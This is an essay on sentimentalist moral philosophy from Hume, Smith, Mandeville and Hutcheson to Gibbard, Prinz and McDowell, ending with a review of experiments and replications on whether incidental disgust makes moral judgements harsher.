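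In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume wrote that the love of fame supports morality by leading people to keep reviewing their own conduct and considering how it looks to those around them. This habit keeps their feelings about right and wrong alive, and in the best people it grows into a respect for themselves as well as for others. For example, a nephew who wonders how his absence would look to his aunt may remember what he thought of a cousin who broke a promise.

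On this account, the love of fame strengthens moral feelings that people already have, so Hume avoids Hutcheson's objection. Stuart-Buttle suggests that Hume took over Locke's insights about reputation but removed their religious framework. This leaves the difficulty that a person who examines himself through his neighbours' eyes will tend to share their judgements, and they may admire the wrong things.

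### Wanting to deserve praise

Smith also wrote that "man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely," and by "lovely" he meant a proper object of love. He thought that people similarly want to be proper objects of praise, even if nobody ever praises them.

Smith supported this with cases in which the praise people receive differs from the praise they deserve. Someone who congratulates the nephew on a visit that another man made is really congratulating the other man, and the nephew should take no more pleasure in it than a woman should take in compliments on a complexion she owes to makeup. People who know they have behaved well find some comfort in it even when nobody else finds out. Men have even given their lives for fame they would not live to enjoy. Smith saw no great difference between applause that comes after one's death and applause that would come if people knew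 the facts.

Undeserved blame is harder to disregard than undeserved praise. Smith thought this was because pain is generally sharper than pleasure, and because an honest man can get rid of undeserved praise by denying it, but people may not believe him when he denies a crime. Jean Calas was innocent of murdering his son, but the authorities at Toulouse broke him on the wheel for it. When a monk urged him to confess at the end, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe him guilty. Calas already deserved a good opinion, so his question suggests that someone can care a great deal about deserving esteem and still need the esteem itself.

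Smith held that nature gave us the desire for approval and the desire to deserve it separately. With only the first, people would have wanted to seem fit for society, and they would have faked virtue and hidden their vices. They needed the second to want to be fit for society. This explains why the second desire is useful, but it could be useful and still have grown out of the first.

It could have grown through habit. A boy whose parents scold him whenever they catch him stealing may come to feel uneasy at the thought of theft, even when he is sure of getting away with it. A miser likewise starts by wanting money for what it buys and ends by loving the coins themselves. Smith himself came close to this view when he wrote that a person who has behaved well shares in applause that never takes place, because he habitually connects applause with such conduct in his imagination.

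But habit does not explain which audience a person imagines. Smith's foolish liar also pictures people admiring him, and he enjoys it because he pictures them as they are, deceived by his story. The nephew could do the same. If he only wanted to feel admired, he would picture his family believing the nurse and avoid thinking about what they would say if they knew. Smith's better suggestion is that we want to be what we ourselves approve of in others. The nephew thinks badly of people who break promises to the sick, and he cannot change that by fooling his aunt.

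This requires the nephew to have already judged other people and to look at himself as he looks at them, but it does not require a further instinct. The love of fame encourages him to look at himself, as Hume said. So the desire to deserve praise can grow with the help of the desire for praise, but it also needs moral judgements that the desire for praise does not provide.

### When nobody is watching

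A driver scrapes a parked car on an empty street at night. If she drives off, nobody will know, so fear of blame gives her little reason to leave a note. Hope of praise gives her little reason either, since the car's owner is unlikely to be pleased with her.

Mandeville proposed a similar test for modesty. He argued that if modesty were a virtue, it would be as strong in the dark as in the light, but seducers know that it is weaker in the dark. He also thought shame could make people behave much worse. A servant with an excellent reputation may kill her newborn because she cannot face the disgrace, though she might have been a tender mother if she had been married.

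Smith thought that a wrongdoer would suffer even if he were certain that no human being would find out and no God would punish him, because he would still feel that he deserved other people's hatred. As evidence, Smith cited criminals whom nobody suspected but who confessed because they found the guilt unbearable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we don't hear about the criminals who felt no guilt and never confessed. Smith also conceded that habitual wrongdoers feel hardly any disgrace. Still, if even some people feel remorse when they are sure that nobody will find out, the fear of actual blame cannot account for all remorse.

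Mandeville's answer was that people who do good in secret are rewarded by the pleasure of contemplating their own worth, so they still act from pride. The driver who leaves a note may feel pleased with herself, but she can feel this only if she thinks that leaving a note is the decent thing to do. Mandeville could say that she learned to think so from adults who flattered her as a child. That may well be true, but she now makes the judgement without anyone there to flatter her.

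### A community with bad standards

Hutcheson observed that robbers have their own moral code. They divide their takings fairly and are loyal to each other. They regard the gang as brave and generous, and think honest, hard-working people are too mean to deserve their wealth. A young robber who wants the gang's esteem will therefore try to be loyal, brave and skilled at robbery.

Wanting to deserve the gang's esteem doesn't help the robber much. He may refuse credit for a robbery he did not commit, and be quietly proud of one the others never heard about. He is sincere, but he still judges himself by the gang's standards. To criticise those standards, Smith needed the impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the gang. Locke could appeal to God's law, and he had reason to. According to Stuart-Buttle, Locke thought that reputation had largely stopped guiding people towards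 virtue after the Roman Empire became Christian, when rulers began to impose their religious opinions on their subjects. Hutcheson blamed the robbers' false beliefs and their narrow view of the public good.

Suppose the young robber begins to pity the people he robs. His friends would despise him for it, so the love of esteem gives him a reason to keep quiet. He might leave the gang because he hopes for the respect of people outside it, but this would not explain why he pitied his victims or why he came to think that robbing them was wrong.

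People can also conform to a standard that they reject. Hutcheson noted that the love of honour often leads us to do things that others admire although we see no good in them ourselves. Ten army officers might each privately think that duelling is wrong but believe that the other nine admire it. Each would then rather fight than look like a coward, and every officer who joins the regiment learns to do the same. The love of esteem explains why they fight, why they watch their own behaviour so anxiously, and how the custom spreads to newcomers, but not why all ten think that duelling is wrong.

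## How a feeling becomes a moral judgement

Sentimentalists, who use feelings to explain moral judgements, have to explain what distinguishes the feelings that produce these judgements from the many that don't. People dislike bad weather, for example, without thinking it wrong. Sentimentalists also have to explain how people can make a moral judgement when the feeling is missing, since someone can think that a tax fraud on the other side of the world is wrong without feeling anything about it.

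Anger at a cheat, shame at one's own lie and calm disapproval of a policy have little in common as experiences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that any one quality runs through all moral thoughts. However, A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher who thought that moral statements express emotion and state no facts, wrote of a special "ethical feeling". Hume also described approval as a peculiar kind of pleasure but, more usefully, gave an account of where that pleasure comes from.

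### Hume: sympathy and its correction

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume compared people to strings tuned alike, which pass their motion to one another. We infer other people's feelings from the causes or effects of those feelings, because we can't perceive them directly. Hume thought that the sight of the bandages and heated irons before a serious operation would fill him with pity and terror.

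Hume explained how inferring that a patient is afraid can make us afraid too, using his theory that the idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in liveliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we always have an extremely lively impression of ourselves, and that some of its liveliness passes to our ideas of people who resemble us or are close to us. All human beings resemble us to some extent, in their bodies and in what pleases and hurts them. Our idea of the patient's fear can therefore become lively enough to turn into fear.

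A reader who learns that J. worked while the couple ate lunch forms an idea of how this felt, and the idea turns into a faint version of his hurt. She traces the hurt to the neighbour's meanness, so thinking about his meanness displeases her, and this displeasure is her disapproval. Hume insisted that we disapprove of lasting character traits, and that a single act matters only as a sign of such a trait. If she found out that the neighbour was usually generous but had just received terrible news, she would think less badly of him.

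Hume saw that bias was a problem for this account. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet we approve equally of the same qualities in China and in England. If the neighbour were the reader's brother, she would probably feel more for him and less for J. If J. were her husband, she might be furious. People who judged from such positions would constantly contradict each other, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed.

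Hume thought people avoid this by adopting a common point of view. They set aside their own interests and sympathise with those who have dealings with the person they are judging. In this case they would consider J., the neighbour's wife and anyone else who might help the man. The neighbour's sister and J.'s wife could then agree that he is mean, although they feel very differently about him.

We make similar corrections when we look at things from a distance. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful. A master may likewise feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from Roman history. He doesn't call the servant the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if both men were equally close to him.

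Hume admitted that feelings often resist this correction, and that people may then correct only their language. This helps with the distant tax fraud, because someone who feels nothing about it can still know that he would be angry if it happened in his own town. But he then has a belief about a feeling, not the feeling itself, and it is unclear which of the two Hume took to be the moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four interpretations. On the first, the judgement is a feeling or expresses one, and on the second, it describes the feelings that a spectator has or would have from the common point of view. On the third, it is a belief that the trait can cause such feelings, and on the fourth, Hume recognised both a feeling and a separate moral belief.

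Hume also considered people whose good qualities do nobody any good. Suppose J. had spent the past year in a foreign prison. He would be as kind as ever, but he could not help anyone, so there would be no grateful neighbour to sympathise with. Hume wrote that "Virtue in rags is still virtue" and explained this by how imagination works. A well-planned house pleases us even if we know nobody will ever live in it, because seeing the plan easily leads us to imagine the comfort it would provide. In the same way, thinking of J.'s kindness leads us to imagine the pleasure it would normally give. Kindness pleases us more when it succeeds, but we don't call the lucky person more virtuous, because we know that bad luck can make any good character useless.

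Hume can also use sympathy with people in general to respond to Butler's example of a thief who takes from one man and gives to another without reducing total happiness. Hume granted that a single act of justice may do harm, as when a judge takes money from a poor man and gives it to a rich one, but thought we approve of it because the whole system of property benefits society and we sympathise with everyone who depends on that system. We could condemn the theft for the same reason.

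### Smith: changing places

Smith thought that we usually come to share another person's feeling by imagining ourselves in their situation. We cannot sense what a man on the rack is suffering, so we imagine the same torments happening to us and feel something similar but weaker. Smith noticed that people watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their own bodies as though they were on it.

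What we feel for another person depends partly on his situation. Until we know what provoked an angry stranger, we are more likely to side with his enemies, since we can see the danger they are in. If his anger simply spread to us, we would be angry with them too. We may also feel something on another person's behalf that he does not feel himself. We blush for a man who does not know he is being rude, because we imagine how embarrassed we would be in his place.

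Smith's onlooker then compares the feelings he has in imagination with the other person's actual feelings. If they match, he approves of the other person's feelings as suited to their cause. If a friend wails over a small loss, the onlooker finds he could not be so upset about it himself and thinks the friend weak. Smith said that we judge opinions the same way, since approving of someone's opinion means agreeing with it.

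Hume objected in a letter to Smith that sympathy can't always be pleasant, because sharing someone's grief is painful. If it were always pleasant, a hospital would be more entertaining than a ball. Smith replied in a later edition that sympathy involves two feelings. The shared grief hurts, but noticing that our feelings agree with another person's is always pleasant, and approval consists in this second feeling.

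Smith also explained how people can approve of an emotion while feeling nothing themselves. In his example, we pass a stranger in deep distress in the street and learn that his father has just died. We may be too busy to share his grief, but we approve of his grief because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to think about his situation. Smith called this "conditional sympathy", and it works much like Hume's correction.

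To judge that someone deserves reward or punishment, we have to consider the people affected by the act as well as whether the agent's feelings were proper. In *The Analysis of the Sense of Merit and Demerit*, a chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith wrote that our sense of merit combines a direct sympathy with the agent's motives and an indirect sympathy with the gratitude of whoever benefits. The sense of demerit combines a dislike of the agent's motives and sympathy with the resentment of whoever suffers.

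In J.'s case, the reader has to imagine herself in two people's places. She first imagines being the neighbour, with a new skylight and a tired man on the roof, and finds that she would have asked him to lunch, so she cannot go along with the neighbour's motives. She then imagines being J. when the neighbour went off to dive without him, and finds that she would resent it. She therefore thinks that the neighbour deserves J.'s resentment and perhaps a few sharp words. If J. had smashed the skylight in revenge, she could no longer share his anger, and he would lose some of her approval.

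Other people may react differently from the reader when they imagine being J., so she needs a standard that does not depend on her own temper. Smith held that resentment and gratitude are proper when every impartial spectator entirely sympathises with them. This spectator knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, but otherwise has ordinary human feelings. People can also judge themselves by this standard. If a neighbour tried to see his own conduct as the spectator would, he might realise that he could not approve of it.

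In *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, Kauppinen (2009) describes the spectator as entering each person's situation in turn, but without that person's biases. Kauppinen warns against picturing the spectator as someone who watches from outside and adds up everyone's satisfactions. People build their idea of the spectator from the reactions of actual parents and friends, Kauppinen says, so they may aim at impartiality and still carry over some of their community's prejudices.

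### Where Hume and Smith disagree

Kauppinen compares the two accounts using a story much like J.'s. Paul carried John's belongings to a new flat. Now Paul is moving and asks for help, but John would rather stay at home and watch the television that Paul dragged up the stairs.

Suppose Paul had never helped John and barely knew him. Paul might still be upset by the refusal, and we might feel sorry for him, but we would probably think he had no right to complain. On Smith's account, we would not disapprove of John, because we would not resent him if we were in Paul's place. If disapproval were just displeasure at what upsets people, we would disapprove of him. Now suppose Paul did help John but is so good-natured that he cheerfully shrugs off the refusal. He has no displeasure for us to share, yet we still disapprove of John. Smith can explain this, because we would resent John if we were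 in Paul's place.

The cheerful Paul is less of a problem for Hume than Kauppinen suggests. Hume thought that a virtue is still a virtue when circumstances keep it from doing good ("virtue in rags"). In the same way, John's selfishness is still a vice, since it would upset most people even though it happens not to upset Paul. The undeserving Paul is harder for Hume to explain. Hume could argue that a man who helped every stranger who asked would soon neglect his own family, so a willingness to refuse is useful overall. This may be true, but most people wouldn't need to work that out to see that Paul had no claim on John. Smith similarly thought that we first approve of good judgement because it is accurate, and that its usefulness is an "after-thought".

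The two accounts also differ on the neighbour's uselessness with a hammer. Hume held that we approve of any quality of mind that is useful or immediately agreeable to the person who has it or to others. He therefore praised a talent for business alongside generosity, and observed that many people would sooner admit to the greatest crimes than have others think them stupid. By this standard, being hopeless at practical tasks is a minor vice. But someone who imagines being J. does not resent the man's clumsiness, so in Smith's scheme the neighbour deserves no punishment for it.

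Smith seems to me closer to what people mean by calling something wrong. His general account of approval is still too broad, because we can also go along with a shrewd investment or somebody's taste in wine, but sympathy with resentment narrows it. Kauppinen develops this into a general proposal that an attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from imagining how any informed and unbiased person would react in the place of those affected. For acts without a victim, he uses an onlooker's reaction instead. He treats moral judgements made in a flash of anger, or without any emotion, as depending on this fuller process.

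### Rules, norms and dispositions

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who also works in psychology, thinks that ordinary rules largely explain how feelings become moral judgements. People can learn rules of all kinds, including which fork to use. They also have emotional reactions that are not yet moral, such as distress at another's suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nichols hypothesises that a rule seems moral, and not merely conventional, when it forbids something that already upsets people. Breaking such a rule seems wrong whatever anyone in charge says. He draws some support from studies of psychopaths, who lack the usual reactions and appear to confuse moral and conventional rules.

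This deals with both of the original difficulties. An earthquake upsets people without seeming wrong, because it breaks no rule. Someone can apply the rule against fraud to a distant case without being upset, because the emotion has already given the rule its authority. Smith thought people make most of their moral judgements by general rules, which they build from their emotional reactions to particular cases.

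But some rules have emotional backing without seeming fully moral. A dinner guest who spits into his own glass and then drinks from it breaks a rule of etiquette and disgusts the table, yet many people would call this revolting rather than immoral. Nichols can reply that the case still fits his prediction, because the spitting would seem unacceptable even if the host allowed it. This fairly defends his account of why some rules seem independent of authority, but it leaves out the thought that the guest has wronged someone or deserves blame, which people add when they move from "revolting" to "wrong".

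Other philosophers have tried to capture this extra element by looking at what people do with their attitudes. Simon Blackburn describes a ladder that rises from simple preferences to preferences we want other people to share, and eventually to preferences whose absence in others we oppose. Alexander Miller replies that someone who dislikes Wagner's music may approve of her own dislike and resist any attempt to change it, without making a moral judgement. Demanding that others share an attitude is not enough for a moral judgement either. If everyone came to dislike murder only because it is ugly, a person who thinks murder morally wrong would not be satisfied.

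Allan Gibbard holds that to think an act wrong is to accept norms on which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it, unless there is an excuse such as ignorance or force. Accepting a norm, on this view, is a state of mind that tends to govern what we do and feel, and that we are prepared to avow when we discuss how to live. It is not a belief in a fact. Gibbard thinks that humans evolved the capacity to accept norms because it let them coordinate by talking. Someone who feels no anger about fraud at the moment can still judge it wrong, because he still accepts a norm against it.

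Kauppinen objects that people can have odd reasons for favouring guilt. He imagines a politician whose affair has become public. The politician decides that he ought to feel guilty for his family's sake, because he could then apologise sincerely, but he still thinks the affair was harmless. He therefore accepts a norm that calls for guilt without thinking that he did wrong.

Gibbard's defenders can answer that the norm has to call for guilt because of what the act was like, rather than because of what feeling guilty would achieve. This answers the politician case, but it is less effective against one that Kauppinen takes from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in which a family dismiss their foreign housekeeper because his presence makes the children unhappy. The parents might think that guilt fits what they did to him but still believe that dismissing him was right, all things considered.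 Gibbard also cannot define guilt as the feeling of having done wrong, since he uses guilt to explain what it is to think something wrong. He has to treat it as a recognisable pattern of feeling and behaviour that people can have without judging that they did wrong.

Jesse Prinz stays closer to the older view that the emotion is the judgement. He uses "sentiment" for a standing disposition to feel a family of emotions towards a kind of act. For example, a person with a sentiment against stealing tends to be angry when others steal and to feel guilty if she steals herself. For Prinz, a moral judgement is the emotion that results when something sets off this disposition. The family of emotions helps to separate moral anger from irritation, since a person can be irritated by what others do without tending to feel guilty when he does the same.

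The obvious objection is that people make calm moral judgements. A tired judge might condemn the fortieth burglary of the month without feeling any emotion. A defender of Prinz can reply that the judge still has the disposition and is relying on it, much as someone can call an old joke funny without laughing. I think this is the best reply, but it means that the judge is no longer making his judgement by having an emotion. The defender then has to say what else the judge is doing when he condemns the burglary.

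### Reid's objection

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who succeeded Adam Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, argued in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that moral approval involves a real judgement, which can be true or false. He accepted that approval usually involves a feeling too, but held that the feeling depends on the judgement.

One of Reid's arguments that moral remarks do not report feelings is that people can contradict them without insulting the speaker. If I say that a man acted well, I have said something about him, and you can disagree without insulting me. If I say that his conduct gave me an agreeable feeling, I have said something about myself, and if you contradict that, you are calling me a liar.

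Reid also observed that moral feelings disappear when we change our minds about the facts, and he took this as evidence that the judgement comes before the feeling. If we admire a man for exerting himself in a good cause and then learn that somebody bribed him, our admiration vanishes at once. But the belief that changes here is about money, and Hume held that reason must get the facts straight before sentiment responds. If readers learned that the neighbour had secretly paid J., they would stop being annoyed with him. This would show only that their annoyance depended on thinking J. was unpaid, not that they had to judge the neighbour's conduct wrong before they could feel annoyed.

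The argument from contradiction is harder to answer. Sentimentalists can reply by distinguishing between expressing a state of mind and reporting it. Someone who says that the sun is shining expresses a belief about the sun, but does not report that she has it. According to expressivists such as Blackburn and Gibbard, someone who calls the neighbour's conduct wrong similarly expresses disapproval of it without reporting that she disapproves. You can then contradict her by expressing the opposite attitude, without denying that she feels as she does.

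This is a good answer to Reid, but expressivists still need to explain how moral sentences work in arguments. A person can accept the sentence "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so the first half of the sentence does not seem to express disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expressivists have tried to explain inferences that use such sentences through agreement and disagreement between attitudes, and that their attempts remain controversial.

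### Whose feelings is the judgement about?

Some sentimentalists hold that a moral judgement is an ordinary belief about feelings. On the simplest version, to say that the neighbour did wrong is to say that one disapproves of what he did. Hume sometimes wrote as if he held this view. It helps explain why moral judgements move people, since anyone who accurately reports her disapproval must feel it.

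But the simple view makes disagreement hard to understand, a problem G. E. Moore pressed in 1912. Suppose one reader says that the neighbour did wrong and her friend says that he did not. If each is only reporting a feeling, both can be telling the truth, and they disagree no more than two people who give different answers when asked their names. The simple view also leaves too little room for moral error. A reader could be wrong about the neighbour only by misreading her own feelings, and she would correct the mistake by examining those feelings more carefully.

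Gilbert Harman responds that people who call something wrong presuppose that their listeners share their moral standards, so they can disagree about what those standards imply. This works for two friends who both think that favours deserve some return, but people also disagree with long-dead slave owners, who share few of their standards and are not part of the conversation. Others suggest that the disagreement lies in the attitudes themselves. One reader wants the neighbour to suffer some reproach and the other does not, so they cannot both get what they want. But two children who both want the last slice of cake are also in conflict, and neither need think the other mistaken.

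Roderick Firth avoided these problems in 1952 by replacing the speaker with an ideal observer. On this kind of view, to judge an act wrong is to believe that any such observer would react against it. Firth worked out the observer's traits by asking why people dismiss each other's moral opinions. They do so when the other person is ignorant of the facts, fails to imagine them vividly, takes sides, is carried away by emotion or is inconsistent. The ideal observer therefore knows everything, imagines it vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal.

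Two people can now really disagree, because they hold opposing beliefs about how the observer would react. They can also both be wrong. Some cases might have no answer, since two ideal observers who began with different sensibilities might still react differently after all the corrections. Motivation is the greater difficulty, because disapproval tends to move the person who feels it, but a belief about somebody else's disapproval need not move anyone. Joyce made this point with the comparison to the drunken Vikings.

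A follower of Smith might reply that the neighbour would be incoherent if he believed every impartial spectator would want him to repay J. but had no wish to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches this reply and points out that it assumes the spectator's attitudes already have authority for us. Many people do grant them that authority, because they grew up wanting to deserve other people's good opinion. But then their motive comes from their concern for the spectator, and a person without that concern could have the belief without the motive.

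Kauppinen's later solution is to separate how things morally seem to a person from what that person judges. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to reveal where Jim, a runaway slave, is hiding, but doing so seems wrong to him. Kauppinen thinks such appearances are emotional and move people, while considered judgements are beliefs about an ideal standard and may not move them. This fits Huck well, but it means giving up the claim that every moral judgement carries a motive, which was the first premise of Hume's argument against reason.

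### Feelings that an act deserves

John McDowell and David Wiggins proposed that moral judgements are about which feelings something merits. Thinking that a neighbour's conduct is shameful means thinking that it deserves shame, whether or not anyone feels ashamed of it. People can disagree about what feelings something deserves, and a whole community can be wrong about it. If people everywhere came to approve of slavery, it would not follow that slavery deserved their approval.

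McDowell also had an answer to the problem of motivation. He compared a faithful husband who is hardly tempted with one who has to struggle. Both do the right thing, but he thought that the first man sees clearly what matters, while competing desires cloud the second man's view. In his view, to see fully that an act is called for is already to be moved to do it. Critics doubt this, because it seems possible to see a situation exactly as a good person does and still not care.

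The more common complaint is that the account is circular. "Merits" is an evaluative word, so anyone who asks what it is for an act to be wrong learns only that the act deserves a certain response. We also can't say that an act deserves a response whenever there is a good reason to have that response. If a demon threatens to destroy you unless you admire it, you have an excellent reason to admire it, but this doesn't make the demon admirable.

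D'Arms and Jacobson try to exclude such reasons by asking whether an emotion presents its object accurately. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be accurate even if feeling it would be unkind or unwise. The idea works well for envy, but resentment, on a natural view, presents the neighbour as having wronged J. It is then accurate only if he did wrong J., so we have explained wrongness by an emotion whose accuracy we can assess only if we already know what is wrong.

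McDowell accepted the circle. He thought that moral properties and our responses to them are like siblings: neither comes before the other, and we can only understand them together. This may be a reasonable account of what a word means. People who understand "funny" also know what it is to be amused, and probably no one could teach them one without the other. But it is less satisfactory as an explanation of why human beings make moral judgements at all, because judging that a feeling is merited already looks like a moral judgement.

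Smith had offered a way out of the circle. He complained that philosophers who explained virtue by the fitness of our feelings gave no precise measure of fitness, and claimed that the only one was "the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator". On this view, J.'s resentment is merited because such a spectator would share it. This works as long as we can describe the spectator without moral words, but J.'s neighbour can still ask why that spectator's feelings should decide what he deserves.

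## What experiments show about emotion and moral judgement

Experiments can test claims about how people come to judge J.'s neighbour, but they can't show why an impartial spectator's feelings should matter to him. If a feeling causes a moral judgement, changing the feeling should change the judgement. If moral judgement requires feeling, people who feel very little should judge badly or not at all. Psychologists have tested both predictions, and have also looked for benevolence and the love of esteem in how people behave.

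### Haidt's model and the incest interviews

Until about 1990, research on moral judgement mostly followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that such judgement came mainly from deliberate reasoning (Landy and Goodwin, 2015, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*). In 2001, Haidt proposed a social intuitionist model in which feeling comes first. On this model, someone who hears about an act has a quick, automatic feeling that produces her verdict. She usually starts to reason only afterwards, when she has to defend the verdict to other people, and she then argues for it as a lawyer argues for a client.

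Some of Haidt's evidence came from interviews about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of a deformed child or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled out both. Many then admitted that they could not explain their verdict, but kept it. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded that the reasons people offer do not produce their verdicts.

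In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported that people treated some disgusting but harmless acts, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it, as moral offences and not just as breaches of custom. This contradicted the psychologist Elliot Turiel's view that people class an act as a moral offence only if it causes harm.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replied that there is very little evidence that these people lacked reasons. A person can respond to a reason without being able to state it on the spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, following Peter Railton, that even incest that turns out to be harmless carries a serious risk of emotional harm, and that the brother might feel differently about it at his sister's wedding three years later. Similarly, we have reason to condemn a drunk driver even if he gets home safely. Edward Royzman and colleagues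 later asked people whether they believed the story, and many did not accept that the couple would come to no harm, so they were judging a riskier act than the one Haidt had described.

These criticisms remove much of the support the interviews gave Haidt, but they do not show that people reasoned their way to the verdict. Someone might sense the danger to the siblings through a feeling of alarm. The interviews show that people often cannot retrace how they reached a verdict, which would be true whether a feeling or an unnoticed inference produced it.

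### Adding disgust from outside

Experimenters can separate emotion from moral judgement by giving people a feeling that has nothing to do with the act they are judging, which psychologists call an incidental emotion. Disgust works better than anger for this because a bad smell can cause it without anyone having misbehaved. People usually get angry because they think someone has done wrong, so an experimenter who makes them angry may also put the idea of wrongdoing into their heads.

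Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims about disgust. The elicitation hypothesis is that moral offences cause disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust makes people harsher about acts they already condemn. The moralization hypothesis, which few researchers have tested, is that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the earliest experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word. They rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared.

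In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues tested the effect of disgust on moral judgement in several ways. Some participants sat in a room treated with a novelty "fart spray", and they condemned various offences more severely than people in fresh air. Others worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience or watched the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. They also gave harsher ratings, but only if they tended to pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. In another of Schnall's studies, people who washed their hands after watching the film clip judged less harshly than people who did not.

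Other laboratories had mixed results. A team that repeated the hand-washing study had a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but found no effect. Another team could not reproduce the spray result. In one experiment, participants learned to feel disgust at the word "part", much as Wheatley and Haidt's participants had at "take", but this made no difference to their ratings.

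Even the laboratories that found an effect of disgust often found it only in particular groups, such as people with poor control of their attention, people who are bad at telling their emotions apart, or Japanese participants who scored low on mindfulness. Each of these findings has a plausible explanation. For example, someone who realises that a film has made her feel sick is less likely to let that feeling affect her judgement of a shoplifter. But a researcher who divides participants in enough ways will eventually find a group in which disgust seems to matter, even if it has no effect on anyone.

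Landy and Goodwin therefore collected every experiment they could find, 51 in all, including 20 unpublished ones. The experiments had 5,102 participants in total, and 50 of them tested whether disgust amplifies moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin measured the effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Across the 50 experiments, *d* was 0.11. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen participant from the comparison group about 53 times out of 100.

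Even this small effect may not be real. The published experiments had an average *d* of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which is practically zero. Small published experiments also tended to report large effects, a pattern that appears when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard procedure to estimate how many results were missing and what they would have been. The procedure added ten results, which lowered the estimated average to −0.01. This correction is partly guesswork, but it agrees with the unpublished results they found. Weak disgust does not explain the failures to find an effect, because the great majority of the experimenters had checked that their participants were disgusted.

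### The bitter drink

The effect was largest in experiments that used tastes or smells. In one of these, in 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and the philosopher Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a shot of water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive, and asked them to judge six characters, including a shoplifter, a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. The people who drank the bitters were much harsher than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen bitters drinker would be harsher than a randomly chosen water drinker nearly 80% of the time.

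In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined eleven repetitions of this experiment at eight American and European universities, with 1,137 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. The bitters worked as intended, with the people who drank them rating them 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of moral wrongness was 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch.

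In the repetitions, people were slightly harsher after the pleasant punch than after the revolting bitters. One of the statistical analyses found that the bitters made people harsher than water did, but not harsher than the punch did. If disgust made people harsher, both differences should have appeared. The people who drank bitters were also more likely to guess at least part of the experiment's purpose, which may have affected their answers. The original experiment found its largest effect among political conservatives, but it had only 19 of them. In the repetitions, conservatives gave harsher ratings after the punch than after the bitters. A register of replications, FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment and records this one as a failure.

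*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a more recent review, reaches the opposite conclusion. It combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found that disgust makes moral judgements more severe, with an effect of 0.40 on a scale very close to *d*. But nearly half of these studies only measured whether people who are more easily disgusted also hold stricter moral attitudes, which does not show that disgust causes strictness. The effect was 0.30 for passing disgust, as opposed to a lasting tendency to feel it.

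That is still nearly three times Landy and Goodwin's figure, and the difference probably comes from what each team included. Salvo and colleagues used only published papers, which excluded the kind of unpublished study that had lowered the earlier average. They included the original experiment with the bitter drink but none of its eleven repetitions. They also counted attitudes to homosexuality, political orientation and religiosity as moral outcomes, along with ratings of wrongdoing. The results varied so much that a single average means little. Disgusting surroundings, such as a dirty room, had an effect of 0.05, while unpleasant tastes, smells, sounds and pictures had an effect of 0.41. Disgust had almost no effect on judgements about social issues and a larger effect on judgements about sex and religion. This contrast disappeared when the team left out extreme results.

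The replications are better evidence than the review because the researchers could not choose which results to report after seeing them. Incidental disgust probably has little or no effect on most moral judgements. It may have some effect on attitudes to sex and religion, where people's thoughts often involve disgust anyway.

These results are evidence against Haidt's version of sentimentalism, but not against Hume's or Smith's. Someone who judges a shoplifter more harshly because the room smells has let her own discomfort affect her judgement, and both philosophers expected people to correct for such influences.

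### Disgust as a result of judgement

There is better evidence that moral offences cause disgust. After reading about one, people are more likely to complete the letters REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift. Salvo and colleagues estimated the effect of moral offences on disgust at 0.55 across 78 studies. Royzman and the psychologist Robert Kurzban suggest that people who pull a disgusted face at a cheat may be deliberately signalling disapproval, and may not feel any physical disgust.

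A rationalist can accept all of this, because people may judge that a man has cheated before they feel disgusted with him, as Reid thought they did.

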